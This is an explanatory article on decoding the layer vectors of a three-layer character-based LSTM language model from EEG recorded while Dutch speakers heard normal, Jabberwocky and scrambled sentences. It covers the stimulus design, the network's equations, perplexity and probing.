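# Comparing the Layers of a Recurrent Language Model with Human EEG to Locate Syntactic and Semantic Information

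## What is compared: a recurrent language model and the brain's response to words

Comparing the layers of a language model with recordings of the human brain can help show what kind of linguistic information each layer carries. A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It turns every word into long lists of numbers. These numbers result from training on large amounts of text, and nobody chooses what they stand for. Electroencephalography (EEG) records part of the brain's response to the same words as small voltage changes on the scalp. Researchers can fit a statistical model, called a decoder, that predicts the language model's numbers from the EEG. If the prediction works for one layer but not another, or for ordinary sentences but not scrambled ones, the difference is a clue to what information the layer carries.

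In *From Language to Language-ish*, Hashemzadeh, Kaufeld and colleagues (2020) compared a recurrent language model with three main layers to EEG from 27 native speakers listening to Dutch. They wanted to know where the model carries syntax and where it carries semantics. One of their sentences was *Lange mannen bouwen huisjes en de lieve honden brengen planken* ("Tall men build houses ..."). Its syntax is the way the words combine. *Lange* belongs with *mannen*, *mannen* is the subject of *bouwen*, *bouwen* is plural because its subject is plural, and *en* joins two clauses. Its semantics is the meaning of each word and of the combination (men do the building, and houses are the result).

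Grammar or meaning can change while the other stays mostly the same. Replacing *huisjes* with *bruggen* ("bridges") keeps the grammar the same but changes what the men build. Using a singular verb, as in *mannen bouwt*, makes the grammar wrong, but the meaning is still clear. But the two are never completely separate, because who does what in a sentence depends on its structure.

### What EEG records, and why one response is so noisy

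*Time is of the Essence* (Beres, 2017), a review of EEG in language research, traces the EEG signal to pyramidal cells, a type of neuron in the cortex. When one neuron signals to another, the voltage around the receiving cell shifts for up to 200 milliseconds. An electrode on the scalp picks up the sum of these shifts over a large number of cells that do the same thing at the same time. The impulses that travel along a neuron last about a millisecond each, which is too brief for the electrode to detect.

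Brain tissue, skull and scalp weaken and blur the voltage on its way out. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, put EEG's precision at milliseconds in time and centimetres in space. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, locates activity to within millimetres, but its signal peaks six to eight seconds after the neurons were active. In that time, someone speaking three words a second says about twenty more. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of the same neural currents, is as fast as EEG and locates activity somewhat better, but it is expensive.

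Two well-studied responses show that EEG registers both meaning and grammar. The N400 is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word whose meaning does not fit the sentence, as in "I take my coffee with cream and dog". A grammatical error such as "All turtles have four leg" does not produce it. The P600, a positive wave at roughly 500 to 800 milliseconds, follows words that break or strain the syntax. Neither is a pure measure of meaning or grammar, since Beres notes that pictures and faces can also produce an N400, and that violations in music and mathematics can produce a P600. In the Dutch study, Hashemzadeh and colleagues kept only the first 400 milliseconds after each word began, so their window closes at about the N400's peak and before the P600 starts. Any trace of grammar in that window must come from earlier responses or from late responses to preceding words.

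Nobody can see the response to one word in the raw recording, since the brain's ongoing activity is several times larger. The standard remedy is to present the stimulus many times and average. Suppose the recording on trial $i$ is $r_i = s + n_i$, where $s$ is the response and $n_i$ is noise with a typical size $\sigma$. The average of $N$ trials keeps $s$ and leaves noise of typical size

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

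so halving the noise takes four times as many trials. Surgical teams who monitor a patient's nerve pathways this way start with perhaps 300 trials per average, according to *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring*, a professional society's position statement.

The remedy assumes that the response is the same on every trial and that the background is random. The first assumption fits connected speech poorly, because words differ in length and hearing the same sentence 300 times is very different from hearing it once. Responses to neighbouring words also overlap. Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger (2025), in *Brain responses vary in duration-modeling strategies and challenges*, point out that a typical response to a stimulus lasts more than 600 milliseconds, so in fluent speech the next word or two will begin before the response to the current one has ended.

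Hashemzadeh and colleagues instead averaged all 27 listeners' recordings for each sentence. Averaging would cut the noise by a factor of about five if the noise were independent from person to person and everyone responded alike. People respond differently, so the average also loses whatever is particular to each listener. The researchers accepted this loss because decoders trained on one person's data did no better than chance. They therefore compare the model with a group average rather than any one person's brain response.

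### How a recurrent model works through a sentence

A recurrent neural network takes a sentence one word at a time and carries a state forward. Hashemzadeh (2021), in *How Brain-Like is an LSTM’s Representation of Nonsensical Language Stimuli?*, the master's thesis that includes the 2020 study, writes the step as

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of numbers that represents word $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the state left over from the word before, and $f$ is a nonlinear function whose parameters training sets. Applied to *Lange mannen bouwen*, the rule gives

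$$h_3 = f(x_3, f(x_2, f(x_1, h_0)))$$

where $h_0$ is a neutral starting state. The state at *bouwen* thus depends on *lange* and *mannen* as well, and on the order in which they came.

The network uses $h_t$ to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that came next. Training includes no explicit grammar rules or definitions, but a state that reflects a plural subject helps to predict a plural verb, and a state that reflects the topic of building helps to predict *houses* over *soup*. So there is reason to expect $h_t$ to contain both syntactic and semantic information.

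Simple recurrent networks learn poorly over long distances. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and the signal shrinks on the way until early words hardly affect the learning. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, solved this with a design, the LSTM, that gives the error a path along which it keeps its size. It could learn links across more than 1,000 steps. The form that Hashemzadeh describes adds to the state $h_t$ a memory cell $c_t$, and three gates control the traffic in and out of the cell:

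$$F_t = \sigma(W_F x_t + U_F h_{t-1} + b_F)$$
$$I_t = \sigma(W_I x_t + U_I h_{t-1} + b_I)$$
$$O_t = \sigma(W_O x_t + U_O h_{t-1} + b_O)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = F_t \odot c_{t-1} + I_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = O_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

$W$, $U$ and $b$ are parameters the network learns. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate $F_t$ sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate $I_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $O_t$ sets how much of the cell is passed to the state.

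In *De mannen met de hond bouwen huisjes* ("The men with the dog build houses"), one entry of the cell state could track whether the subject is plural. At *mannen*, the input gate for that entry would be near 1, so the value is stored. During *met de hond*, the forget gate would stay near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the entry barely changes from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$ and the singular *hond* does not overwrite it. The output gate can then pass the value into the hidden state $h_t$ in time to predict *bouwen*. Real networks rarely keep such information in one entry, which is partly why finding it requires a method.

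Designers usually stack several LSTM layers. Jain and Huth (2018), in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, give the rule for word $t$ in layer $l$ as

$$h_{t,l} = \mathrm{LSTM}(h_{t,l-1},\; h_{t-1,l})$$

Each layer combines the output of the layer below for the current word with its own state from the previous word. Layer 1, which has no layer below it, takes the word's input vector instead. The layer vector $h_{t,l}$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ after the network has processed word $t$. In Jain and Huth's model, each layer vector was 985 numbers long. Because a layer's state depends on earlier words, *honden* has a different layer vector in each sentence where it occurs. The network has three layers, so each occurrence has three vectors.

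### Decoding and encoding

There are two ways to connect layer vectors with brain recordings. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the layer vector, usually with a separate fit for each sensor or each small volume of the brain. Its score measures how well the layer accounts for activity at that place. A decoder predicts the layer vector from brain activity. Hashemzadeh and colleagues write it as a function from $R_t$, the EEG response to word $t$, to $g(S_{1:t})$, the model's vector for that word given the sentence up to that point. The decoder pools all the electrodes, which suits a signal as blurred as EEG, and its score reflects how much of the layer vector can be recovered from the whole recording. The score does not show where in the brain the information is, and it can be high even if the decoder predicts only a small part of the vector correctly.

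Researchers use "encoding" and "decoding" loosely. Hashemzadeh and colleagues at one point cite Jain and Huth as "decoding work", although that study built encoding models, as its title indicates. *Traces of Meaning Itself* uses both encoding and decoding to link word vectors to the same EEG data, recorded from people reading isolated English or German words. The encoding was strongest between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appeared.

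### From single nouns to layers

The approach began with single words. Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, showed nine people 60 concrete nouns with pictures during fMRI. They used a trillion-word text collection to measure how often each noun occurs with each of 25 verbs, such as *eat*, *push* and *fear*, and predicted the activity at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of those 25 values. They trained on 58 nouns, predicted the brain images for the other two, and checked whether the predictions matched the correct images better than the swapped ones. Mean accuracy over the nine people was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing, but only 0.62 when both nouns came from the same category, such as celery and corn. Twelve years later, Hashemzadeh and colleagues used a score derived from this test.

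A noun's verb counts are the same wherever the noun appears, so a model built on them cannot represent context. In *Aligning context-based statistical models of language with brain activity during reading*, Wehbe, Vaswani and colleagues (2014) added context by using a recurrent model. Three people read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in an MEG scanner, seeing each of its 5,176 words for half a second. The researchers likened the network's state to the reader's sense of the story so far, its word vector to what the reader knows about the incoming word, and its output probability to how easily the word fits in. Of the three, the state vector matched the recordings best. The match grew until the word appeared and then faded, as one would expect if the reader's own context was changing. This timing was precise enough to expose a programming error. The match had at first peaked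 one word too early, and the researchers found that their code was returning the wrong state.

Jain and Huth then asked which layer of a three-layer LSTM best matches brain activity. Using fMRI data from six people who listened to more than two hours of stories, they built encoding models from each layer, with 0 to 19 words of preceding context. Layer 2 with long context predicted brain responses best. Layer 1 was already good with no context and improved only modestly with more, while layer 3 was worse than ordinary word vectors at short context and gained the most from longer context. *Data-driven models and computational tools for neurolinguistics* (2020), a review, describes the differences between layers as small, with layer 2 ahead in higher semantic regions and layers 1 and 3 ahead in lower-level ones.

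The other usual reference for the middle-layer advantage is *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019). It compared several networks with fMRI from eight people reading the same *Harry Potter* chapter, and the middle layers did best once the context was longer than 15 words. Only one of the networks, ELMo, was built from LSTMs, although Hashemzadeh and colleagues cite the study as a result about LSTM layers. ELMo had two LSTM layers, so its "middle" layer is the lower of the two. The advantage was clear in BERT and Transformer-XL, which are transformers with 12 and 19 layers. By 2019, the evidence that a middle LSTM layer matches the brain best came mostly from Jain and Huth's single network, using fMRI and encoding models.

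These studies of context all used ordinary stories, in which words, grammar and meaning occur together, so a good match between layer 2 and the brain recordings doesn't show what the two share. To test whether the match survives when sentences lose their meaning or their grammar, Hashemzadeh and colleagues played listeners normal sentences, the same sentences with the words scrambled, and the same sentences with pseudo-words in place of the content words. They expected the match to disappear for the nonsense, but it persisted for the pseudo-word sentences.

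Most recent work of this kind uses large language models, which are transformers. Transformers relate each word directly to the other words in a long window instead of passing a state along. Zhang and colleagues credit such models with much of the field's recent progress. The models can fit brain responses very well. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) reports correlations above 0.7 between predicted and actual fMRI responses at many points in the brain, after 20 hours of listening per person. Researchers still study how layers differ, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines why intermediate layers do best.

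Recurrent models remain of interest partly because, as Wehbe and colleagues noted, an LSTM resembles a listener. Neither can go back to earlier input, so both have to carry the context forward, whereas a transformer can consult the vectors of earlier words whenever it computes a new one. A three-layer network is also small enough to examine completely, and newer recurrent designs have revived the architecture. It is much less certain that recurrence itself makes a model more brain-like. In Toneva and Wehbe's comparison, Transformer-XL, a transformer with a recurrent mechanism added, was the only network whose match with the brain kept improving as the context grew, which seems to favour recurrence. But the purely recurrent ELMo got worse at long context, as BERT did.

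## Choosing sentences that separate grammar from meaning

Researchers usually use subtraction to test whether a decoder relies on grammar, word meanings or the meaning of the whole sentence. They remove one kind of information from normal sentences, repeat the analysis, and attribute any change in the result to what they removed.

Hashemzadeh and colleagues call their three versions of the Dutch material Sentence (the normal sentences), Word-list (the scrambled ones) and Jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The Jabberwocky version replaces the nouns, verbs and adjectives with pseudo-words, which sound like possible Dutch words but have no meaning.

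If the EEG matches a layer because of grammar, decoding should work for Sentence and Jabberwocky but not Word-list. If the match comes from the meanings of single words, decoding should work for Sentence and Word-list but not Jabberwocky. If it depends on the meaning of the whole sentence, decoding should work only for Sentence.

A decoding failure is hard to interpret because changing the words changes both the EEG and the layer vectors. If decoding fails for pseudo-words, listeners may have stopped working out the grammar, or the network, which was trained on Dutch Wikipedia, may have produced poor vectors for strings absent from its training text. Hashemzadeh and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish such causes with their analysis. A success is more informative, provided that the condition really lacks the information it is meant to lack.

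### The Dutch stimuli

Kaufeld, Bosker and colleagues (2020) made the recordings to study how slow brain activity follows natural speech, and reported the study in *Linguistic structure and meaning organize neural oscillations into a content-specific hierarchy*. They list 29 listeners, seven of them men, while Hashemzadeh and colleagues list 27, nine of them men. Either one of the counts is wrong or the smaller group is not the larger one minus two people.

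Each condition has 80 items of ten words. Every Sentence item has the same pattern, and the Jabberwocky item keeps it word for word:

| Position | Word class in the sentence | Sentence | Jabberwocky | Word-list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adjective | *lange* (tall) | *lalve* | *planken* |
| 2 | noun | *mannen* (men) | *wanzen* | *mannen* |
| 3 | verb | *bouwen* (build) | *botren* | *huisjes* |
| 4 | noun | *huisjes* (houses) | *raasjes* | *honden* |
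| 5 | conjunction | *en* (and) | *en* | *de* |
| 6 | determiner | *de* (the) | *de* | *en* |
| 7 | adjective | *lieve* (sweet) | *reeve* | *bouwen* |
| 8 | noun | *honden* (dogs) | *rorden* | *brengen* |
| 9 | verb | *brengen* (bring) | *brargen* | *lange* |
| 10 | noun | *planken* (boards) | *sponken* | *lieve* |

The Word-list items use only two orders. One, shown in the table, is four nouns, a determiner, a conjunction, two verbs and two adjectives. The other is two verbs, two adjectives, a determiner, a conjunction and four nouns. Grouping the words by class and putting *en* right after *de* stops most neighbouring words from forming a phrase. But with only two orders, the lists are as regular as the sentences. In all three conditions, a word's position is a strong clue to its class, which later causes a problem for the decoder.

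Hashemzadeh and colleagues dropped *en* and *de* from the analysis in every condition because both are real words even in Jabberwocky. This left eight words per item, or 640 per condition. The listeners still heard both words and could use them to work out the grammar.

The pseudo-words come from Wuggy, a free program that generates them in Dutch, English and several other languages. A short pseudo-word is easy to build by hand by combining a legal syllable start (*b*), middle (*u*) and end (*p*) into *bup*, but longer words can have billions of possible combinations. Wuggy generates only candidates that resemble the original word in syllable structure and in how often their parts follow one another in the language. For *border*, it offers *bowper*, *curder* and *besder*, among others.

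Hashemzadeh and colleagues say that Wuggy preserves word endings, and in their example it kept the plural *-en*, the adjective's *-e* and the diminutive plural *-jes*. But the program does not guarantee this. Its default English output for *assistant* includes *astontant*, which keeps the ending, and *assissite*, which loses it. Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2022) also used Wuggy for a Dutch experiment in *Effects of Structure and Meaning on Cortical Tracking of Linguistic Units*, where *zusje* ("sister") became *lumse*, losing the diminutive *-je*. Anyone who wants a condition that keeps grammar has to check the endings item by item or write a custom language file, which Wuggy allows.

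### What the recordings first showed

When people listen to speech, slow fluctuations in their EEG tend to line up with its rhythm, which researchers call tracking. Kaufeld and colleagues examined the rates at which phrases (0.8 to 1.1 per second) and words (1.9 to 2.8 per second) occurred in their stimuli. At these word rates, a word lasts roughly 360 to 530 milliseconds, so the decoder's 400-millisecond window covers about one word.

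They measured tracking with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another:

$$MI(\mathrm{EEG}; \mathrm{Speech}) = H(\mathrm{EEG}) + H(\mathrm{Speech}) - H(\mathrm{EEG}, \mathrm{Speech})$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is, and the last term is the joint entropy of the two signals. If the signals are independent, their joint entropy equals the sum of their separate entropies, so the mutual information is zero. The more information the signals share, the larger the mutual information.

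Mutual information was highest for normal sentences at both rates. Tracking at the phrase rate was weaker for Jabberwocky and word lists. To check whether sound alone explained these differences, the researchers also played recordings backwards, which keeps much of the rhythm and frequency content but makes the speech impossible to understand. The differences between conditions disappeared in the reversed versions, which suggests that they came from language rather than acoustics.

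The decoding study left out the reversed recordings. Its network works from spelling, and a reversed recording has no spelling, so there was no obvious vector for the decoder to predict. As a result, the study lacks the original experiment's check on sound.

### What each condition keeps

| | Sentence | Jabberwocky | Word-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical meaning (of single words) | yes | no, except *en* and *de* | yes |
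| Sentence meaning | yes | only an outline | no |
| Word order | yes | yes | no |
| Word endings | yes | yes, if Wuggy kept them | yes, but they no longer link words |
| Sentence melody | yes | yes | no |

Subtraction works best when two conditions differ in only one property, and no pair here does. Jabberwocky and Word-list differ in almost every property. Scrambling a sentence removes its word order, its meaning and its melody, since people don't read a list aloud with the melody of a sentence. If decoding fails for Word-list, any of the three could be the reason. Jabberwocky removes both lexical meaning and most of sentence meaning, so comparing it with normal sentences cannot tell us which of them mattered.

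The entries for Jabberwocky also leave out a disagreement. Hashemzadeh and colleagues treat the condition as containing only syntax and say researchers widely accept that it has no semantics. Both claims seem slightly too strong.

Jabberwocky sentences keep some meaning. *Raasjes* must be several small things, because *-jes* marks a diminutive plural, and a listener can tell that some *rorden* are doing something to some *sponken*. Coopmans and colleagues therefore describe the meaning of a Jabberwocky sentence as underspecified rather than absent. Listeners might also recover some of the original words from their sound, which needs a separate test.

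More importantly, replacing real words with invented ones removes some of the grammar. Verbs differ in which phrases they require. In "put the book on the table", the verb requires a place, whereas in "saw the book on the table" the place is optional and describes the book or the event. Coopmans and colleagues use this pair to show that part of a sentence's structure is stored with its words. A Dutch listener who hears *brengen* ("bring") expects something that someone brings, and perhaps a person or place to bring it to. The invented word *brargen* creates no such expectation. Even its word class is uncertain, because *-en* ends both plural nouns and plural verbs in Dutch, so a listener must work out from word order that *wanzen* is a noun and *botren* a verb.

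Kaufeld and colleagues' sentences make this harder than necessary. Only two of their ten words are function words, the small grammatical words such as *the*, *and* and *with*, and the first clause has none. In Coopmans and colleagues' Jabberwocky example, *De jormen gaat zijn lumse met haar luisberk malpen* ("The jormen will malp his lumse with her luisberk"), five of the nine words are function words, which makes the structure much easier to hear.

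Replacing content words with pseudo-words seems to leave much of a sentence's grammar intact. Pallier and colleagues (2011), in *Cortical representation of the constituent structure*, showed people strings of 12 written words or pseudo-words and varied the size of the phrases within them. In inferior frontal and posterior temporal regions of the left hemisphere, activity rose with phrase size whether or not the content words were real. These regions can apparently build structure from function words and endings alone.

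*What do pseudowords tell us about word processing?* (Martínez-Tomás, Baciero and colleagues, 2025) reviews the other evidence, which comes from EEG responses to grammatical errors. When a pseudo-verb does not agree in number with its pseudo-noun, a negative wave appears over the left front of the scalp at around 300 milliseconds. A word of the wrong class produces a similar wave at around 200 milliseconds. Both resemble the responses to the same errors in real sentences. The late P600 appears after word-class errors in Jabberwocky but not after agreement errors. The decoding study stopped at 400 milliseconds, so it kept the part of the response in which grammar seems least dependent on meaning. This gives some support for using Jabberwocky as a syntax condition in this window, though most of the reviewed studies tested readers, and the Dutch items contained no errors.

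### Adding idioms and nonsense made of real words

In the 2020 data, the drop in phrase tracking from normal sentences to Jabberwocky has two possible explanations. The brain may track phrases more closely when they combine into something meaningful, or it may need real words, with their grammatical properties, to build the phrases. Coopmans and colleagues designed an experiment to decide between these explanations by adding two conditions to the usual three.

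Syntactic prose uses real words in correct grammar but makes no sense, as in *Een prestatie zal het concept naar de mouwen leiden* ("An achievement will lead the concept to the sleeves"). The verb still has everything it requires. Idioms make sense, but their meaning does not come from combining the words. *Een vinger aan de pols houden*, literally "to keep a finger on the wrist", means to check that everything goes right. If tracking depends on a sensible combined meaning, it should fall for both conditions. If it depends on having real words in a real structure, it should stay as high as for normal sentences and fall only for Jabberwocky and word lists.

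The researchers recruited 40 Dutch speakers and analysed data from 38. Each condition had 80 test items, except idioms, which had 90. After the experiment, each listener explained the idioms, and the researchers kept only the ones that listener knew, 78 on average. They played the idioms and the scrambled word lists before the normal sentences so that listeners would not carry the sentences' structure over to the lists.

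The researchers measured phrase tracking in two ways. One compared the EEG with the speech envelope, the rise and fall of the sound's intensity over time. The other replaced the sound with a marker that was 1 during every word that completes a phrase and 0 elsewhere, so that acoustic differences between the recordings could not directly produce a result. They also measured the N400 at the final verb, to confirm that listeners noticed which sentences made sense. The results, relative to normal sentences, were:

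| Condition | Tracking of the sound at the phrase rate | Tracking of marked phrase endings | N400 at the final verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | no difference | no difference | smaller |
| Syntactic prose | weaker | no difference | larger |
| Jabberwocky | weaker | weaker | larger |
| Word list | weaker, forwards and backwards | weaker | not measured |

The N400 shows that listeners processed the conditions differently, but tracking of the phrase markers was about the same for normal sentences, idioms and syntactic prose. Coopmans and colleagues conclude that phrase tracking reflects structure building, which depends on the input words and not on whether the result makes sense. On this view, Jabberwocky weakens tracking because pseudo-words give listeners less information for building structure.

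The evidence for syntactic prose is mixed because tracking of the sound dropped, so the researchers cannot rule out that the recordings sounded different. They also note that many of their phrases paired a determiner with a noun, such as "the boat", which leaves little meaning to combine. The 2020 sentences had many phrases like "tall men", where combining the words matters more, so sensible meaning might have had a larger effect there.

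The EEG tracked phrase markers more closely in syntactic prose than in Jabberwocky, although the words of both are about equally unpredictable. Predictability alone therefore does not explain the weaker tracking of Jabberwocky. This matters especially for language models, which learn by predicting the next word.

Tracking of the phrase markers was also weaker in Jabberwocky than one would expect of a condition that keeps syntax. On a logarithmic scale, it fell by 0.74 from normal sentences to Jabberwocky, which replaces the content words, but by only 0.35 from normal sentences to word lists, which destroy the word order and have no phrases to track. This result does not transfer directly to the decoder, which uses the first 400 milliseconds after each word and ignores phrase rates, but it is evidence against treating a Jabberwocky result as a measure of syntax alone.

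The word lists also had problems. In this experiment, unlike the 2020 one, the difference between sentences and word lists did not shrink reliably when listeners heard the recordings backwards, so at least part of it came from sound. Scrambling also does not reliably remove structure. The example list from Coopmans and colleagues, *De gaat jongen zusje huiswerk zijn haar helpen met*, contains *zijn haar*, which they gloss as "his her" but a Dutch listener can also hear as "his hair", a grammatical phrase.

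### Choices for a new study

The most useful addition to the three conditions is probably syntactic prose. It differs from normal sentences mainly in sentence meaning, the one thing the original conditions cannot isolate, and it keeps the verbs' requirements that Jabberwocky loses. Comparing syntactic prose with Jabberwocky would show what real words contribute, in both meaning and grammar. Syntactic prose also works with any language model, including those that store a fixed vector for each known word and have no vector for pseudowords such as *brargen*. It cannot replace Jabberwocky, because a decoder could succeed on it using the meanings of single words.

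Sentence structures should vary, because with a single pattern, a decoder that picks up only the regular sequence of word classes can appear to have found grammar. Studies of tracking have faced the same objection. *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension* (Lo, Tung and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations that represent a sentence only as a sequence of word vectors, yet still produce rhythms like those in the EEG. The paper's own experiment needed a new condition to separate this explanation from one based on hierarchical structure, and the results favoured hierarchical structure.

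White, Nayman and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing the Language Binding Problem With Dynamic Functional Connectivity*, show that more varied material is practical. They mixed English and Jabberwocky sentences of 5 to 15 words in short stories that accompanied animated films. Brain activity at 30 to 80 cycles per second was stronger for the English sentences, while activity at 4 to 7 cycles per second rose equally for both. Stories keep listeners attentive, but the English sentences described the scene in the film and the Jabberwocky ones did not, so part of the difference could reflect that mismatch.

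Matching the melody is the hardest requirement. Coopmans and colleagues regard the difference in melody between sentences and word lists as inherent in the contrast, and put more weight on comparisons among the conditions with sentence structure. A new study could do the same, and record reversed versions of everything as a check. Very short stimuli allow closer control. *Neural dynamics differentially encode phrases and sentences during spoken language comprehension* compares Dutch phrases such as *De rode vaas* ("The red vase") with sentences such as *De vaas is rood* ("The vase is red"), matched for number of syllables, duration, overall energy, and the colour and object they mention. The pair still differs by the verb *is* and the ending *-e*, which are needed to make the grammar different. Four syllables give a recurrent model very little context, so a study of its layers would need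 longer sentences and would have to accept looser control of their sound.

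## Taking vectors from the layers and probing them first

The Jabberwocky condition limits which language models a study can use. A word-level model stores one vector for each word in a fixed vocabulary and usually replaces every other word with a single "unknown" marker. It would replace all four pseudo-words in *Lalve wanzen botren raasjes* with that same marker. Hashemzadeh and colleagues therefore used the design from *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (Kim, Jernite and colleagues, 2015), which builds a word's vector from its letters. They added a third LSTM layer to the original two because Jain and Huth had used three.

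### From letters to a prediction

For example, the pseudo-word *wanzen* stands in for *mannen*. The 2020 paper doesn't give its layer sizes, so the sizes here come from the smaller of Kim and colleagues' models.

The network adds a start mark and an end mark to the six letters and looks up a learned list of 15 numbers, an embedding, for each of the eight characters. This gives a grid $C$ with 15 rows and eight columns. A filter $H$, a smaller grid of learned weights that covers $w$ neighbouring characters, then slides along the word. At each position $i$ the network computes

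$$f[i] = \tanh(\langle C[*, i:i+w-1],\, H\rangle + b)$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and $b$ is a learned constant. A filter of width three has six positions on *wanzen*, from the start mark plus *wa* to *en* plus the end mark. The network keeps only the highest value:

$$y = \max_i f[i]$$

A filter that responds to *en* plus the end mark would give the same high value for *wanzen* as for *mannen*, so the model can detect an ending on a word it has not seen before. Kim and colleagues expected their filters to pick out morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, such as endings, but the filters generally did not. The resulting vectors still separated prefixes from suffixes. The smaller model has 525 filters, one to six characters wide, so $y$ is a list of 525 numbers.

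A highway network then processes this list:

$$z = t \odot g(W_H y + b_H) + (1 - t) \odot y, \qquad t = \sigma(W_T y + b_T)$$

The function $g$ is nonlinear, and each entry of $t$ lies between 0 and 1. The network keeps an entry of $y$ where $t$ is near 0 and replaces it with a new combination of letter patterns where $t$ is near 1. In Kim and colleagues' larger English model, the words with vectors closest to that of *richard* were *hard*, *rich*, *richer* and *richter* before this step, and *eduard*, *gerard*, *edward* and *carl* after it. The highway step thus seems to make the vectors depend less on how a word is spelled and more on how it is used.

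The vector $z$ enters the first LSTM layer, which combines it with the state left over from *lalve*, and the result passes up through the other two layers. From the top layer's state $h_t$, the network computes the probability that the next word is word $j$ of its vocabulary $V$:

$$P(w_{t+1} = j) = \frac{\exp(h_t \cdot p_j + q_j)}{\sum_{k \in V} \exp(h_t \cdot p_k + q_k)}$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are learned parameters for word $j$. The model takes letters as input but predicts whole words, so it can process *wanzen* but can never predict *botren*.

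Hashemzadeh and colleagues took five vectors for each word. The Embedding vector concatenates the word's character embeddings, the Conv vector concatenates the filter outputs, and LSTM1, LSTM2 and LSTM3 are the vectors from the three LSTM layers. Only the LSTM vectors depend on earlier words.

They took no vector from the highway network, which makes the step from Conv to LSTM1 hard to interpret. In that step, the vector stops mainly representing spelling and also starts to include context, so if a decoder fails on Conv and succeeds on LSTM1, either change could be the reason. A sixth vector, taken after the highway network, would separate the two changes. They could also pass each word through the LSTM layers with no preceding words, as Jain and Huth did.

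### Training and perplexity

The researchers trained the network on one million sentences from Dutch Wikipedia, going through them 40 times. They measured its success by perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

$T$ is the number of words in the test text. A model that always split its probability equally among 108 possible next words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 108. One divided by the perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct next words.

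| Text | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Wikipedia | 108.12 | 0.9% |
| Sentence | 317.91 | 0.3% |
| Jabberwocky | 325.12 | 0.3% |
| Word-list | 1008.23 | 0.1% |

Hashemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the normal sentences score worse than Wikipedia text because each clause has only four words, which leaves little context. The subject matter probably contributes too, since encyclopaedias rarely describe events like a sweet dog bringing a board.

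The model's output vocabulary has no pseudo-words, so the researchers scored its Jabberwocky predictions against the real word in the matching sentence. After *lalve wanzen*, for instance, the score depends on the probability of *bouwen*. The Jabberwocky figure of 325 therefore measures how well the network predicts the real continuation from pseudo-words. It does not differ significantly from the Sentence figure (p = 0.967), but how to interpret that result depends on the rival explanations discussed later, including word form.

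Perplexity depends on the vocabulary and the test text, so it is a poor way to compare models across studies, but it is more useful within one study. In German, the closest relative of Dutch that Kim and colleagues tested, their larger character-based model had a perplexity of 239 after training on about a million words, compared with 286 for a similar word-level model. Handling pseudo-words therefore need not make prediction worse.

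### Before or after the current word

At each word, a researcher could pair the EEG with either of two network states. For *honden* in *de lieve honden*, these are $h_{t-1}$, which the network computed after processing *lieve*, and $h_t$, which it computed after also processing *honden*.

Wehbe and colleagues used the state $h_{t-1}$, whose match with the recordings faded once the word appeared. The network's separate vector for the word itself predicted activity while the word was on the screen. Jain and Huth, like Hashemzadeh and colleagues, instead recorded the activations after feeding in the current word.

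Because $h_t$ contains the current word, a decoder can score well by picking up the listener's response to that word alone. The earlier state, $h_{t-1}$, contains the current word only as far as the context predicts it, so a match would have to come from what the listener remembered or expected. But if the network starts every item from its neutral state, $h_{t-1}$ is identical for all 80 first words, so the decoder cannot use it to tell them apart.

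For EEG recorded in the 400 milliseconds after a word begins, $h_t$ is the natural choice. It also allows a fair comparison with Embedding and Conv, which contain only the current word. However, a high score for an LSTM layer does not by itself show that the decoder has found context. Running the decoder on both states would show how much context contributes.

Even $h_t$ carries little context, because a word in the Dutch items has at most nine words before it. Scores in Jain and Huth's study levelled off only after 10 to 15 words of context. But their second layer improved sharply with a single word of context, so ten-word items may be long enough to reveal differences between layers.

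### The probing experiment

Before using the EEG, the researchers probed each of the five vectors to check what information it contains. A probe is a classifier that learns to predict a linguistic label, such as past or present tense, from a vector. If it does well on new sentences, the label can be recovered from the vector.

For each task, Hashemzadeh and colleagues ran each sentence through the network, averaged its word vectors, and gave the average to a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The sentences came from published test collections, not from the Dutch stimuli. Few such tests exist for Dutch, so they also trained the same architecture on the Penn Treebank, an English corpus, and probed it in English.

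The English tasks come from *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). In some, a classifier must identify the tense of the main verb or whether its subject or object is singular or plural. In coordination inversion, it must detect whether the two clauses of a sentence have been swapped, as in "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". In bigram shift, it must detect whether two neighbouring words have changed places. In tree depth, it must predict the number of levels in the sentence's grammatical structure, and in top constituent, the sequence of large phrases that makes up the sentence.

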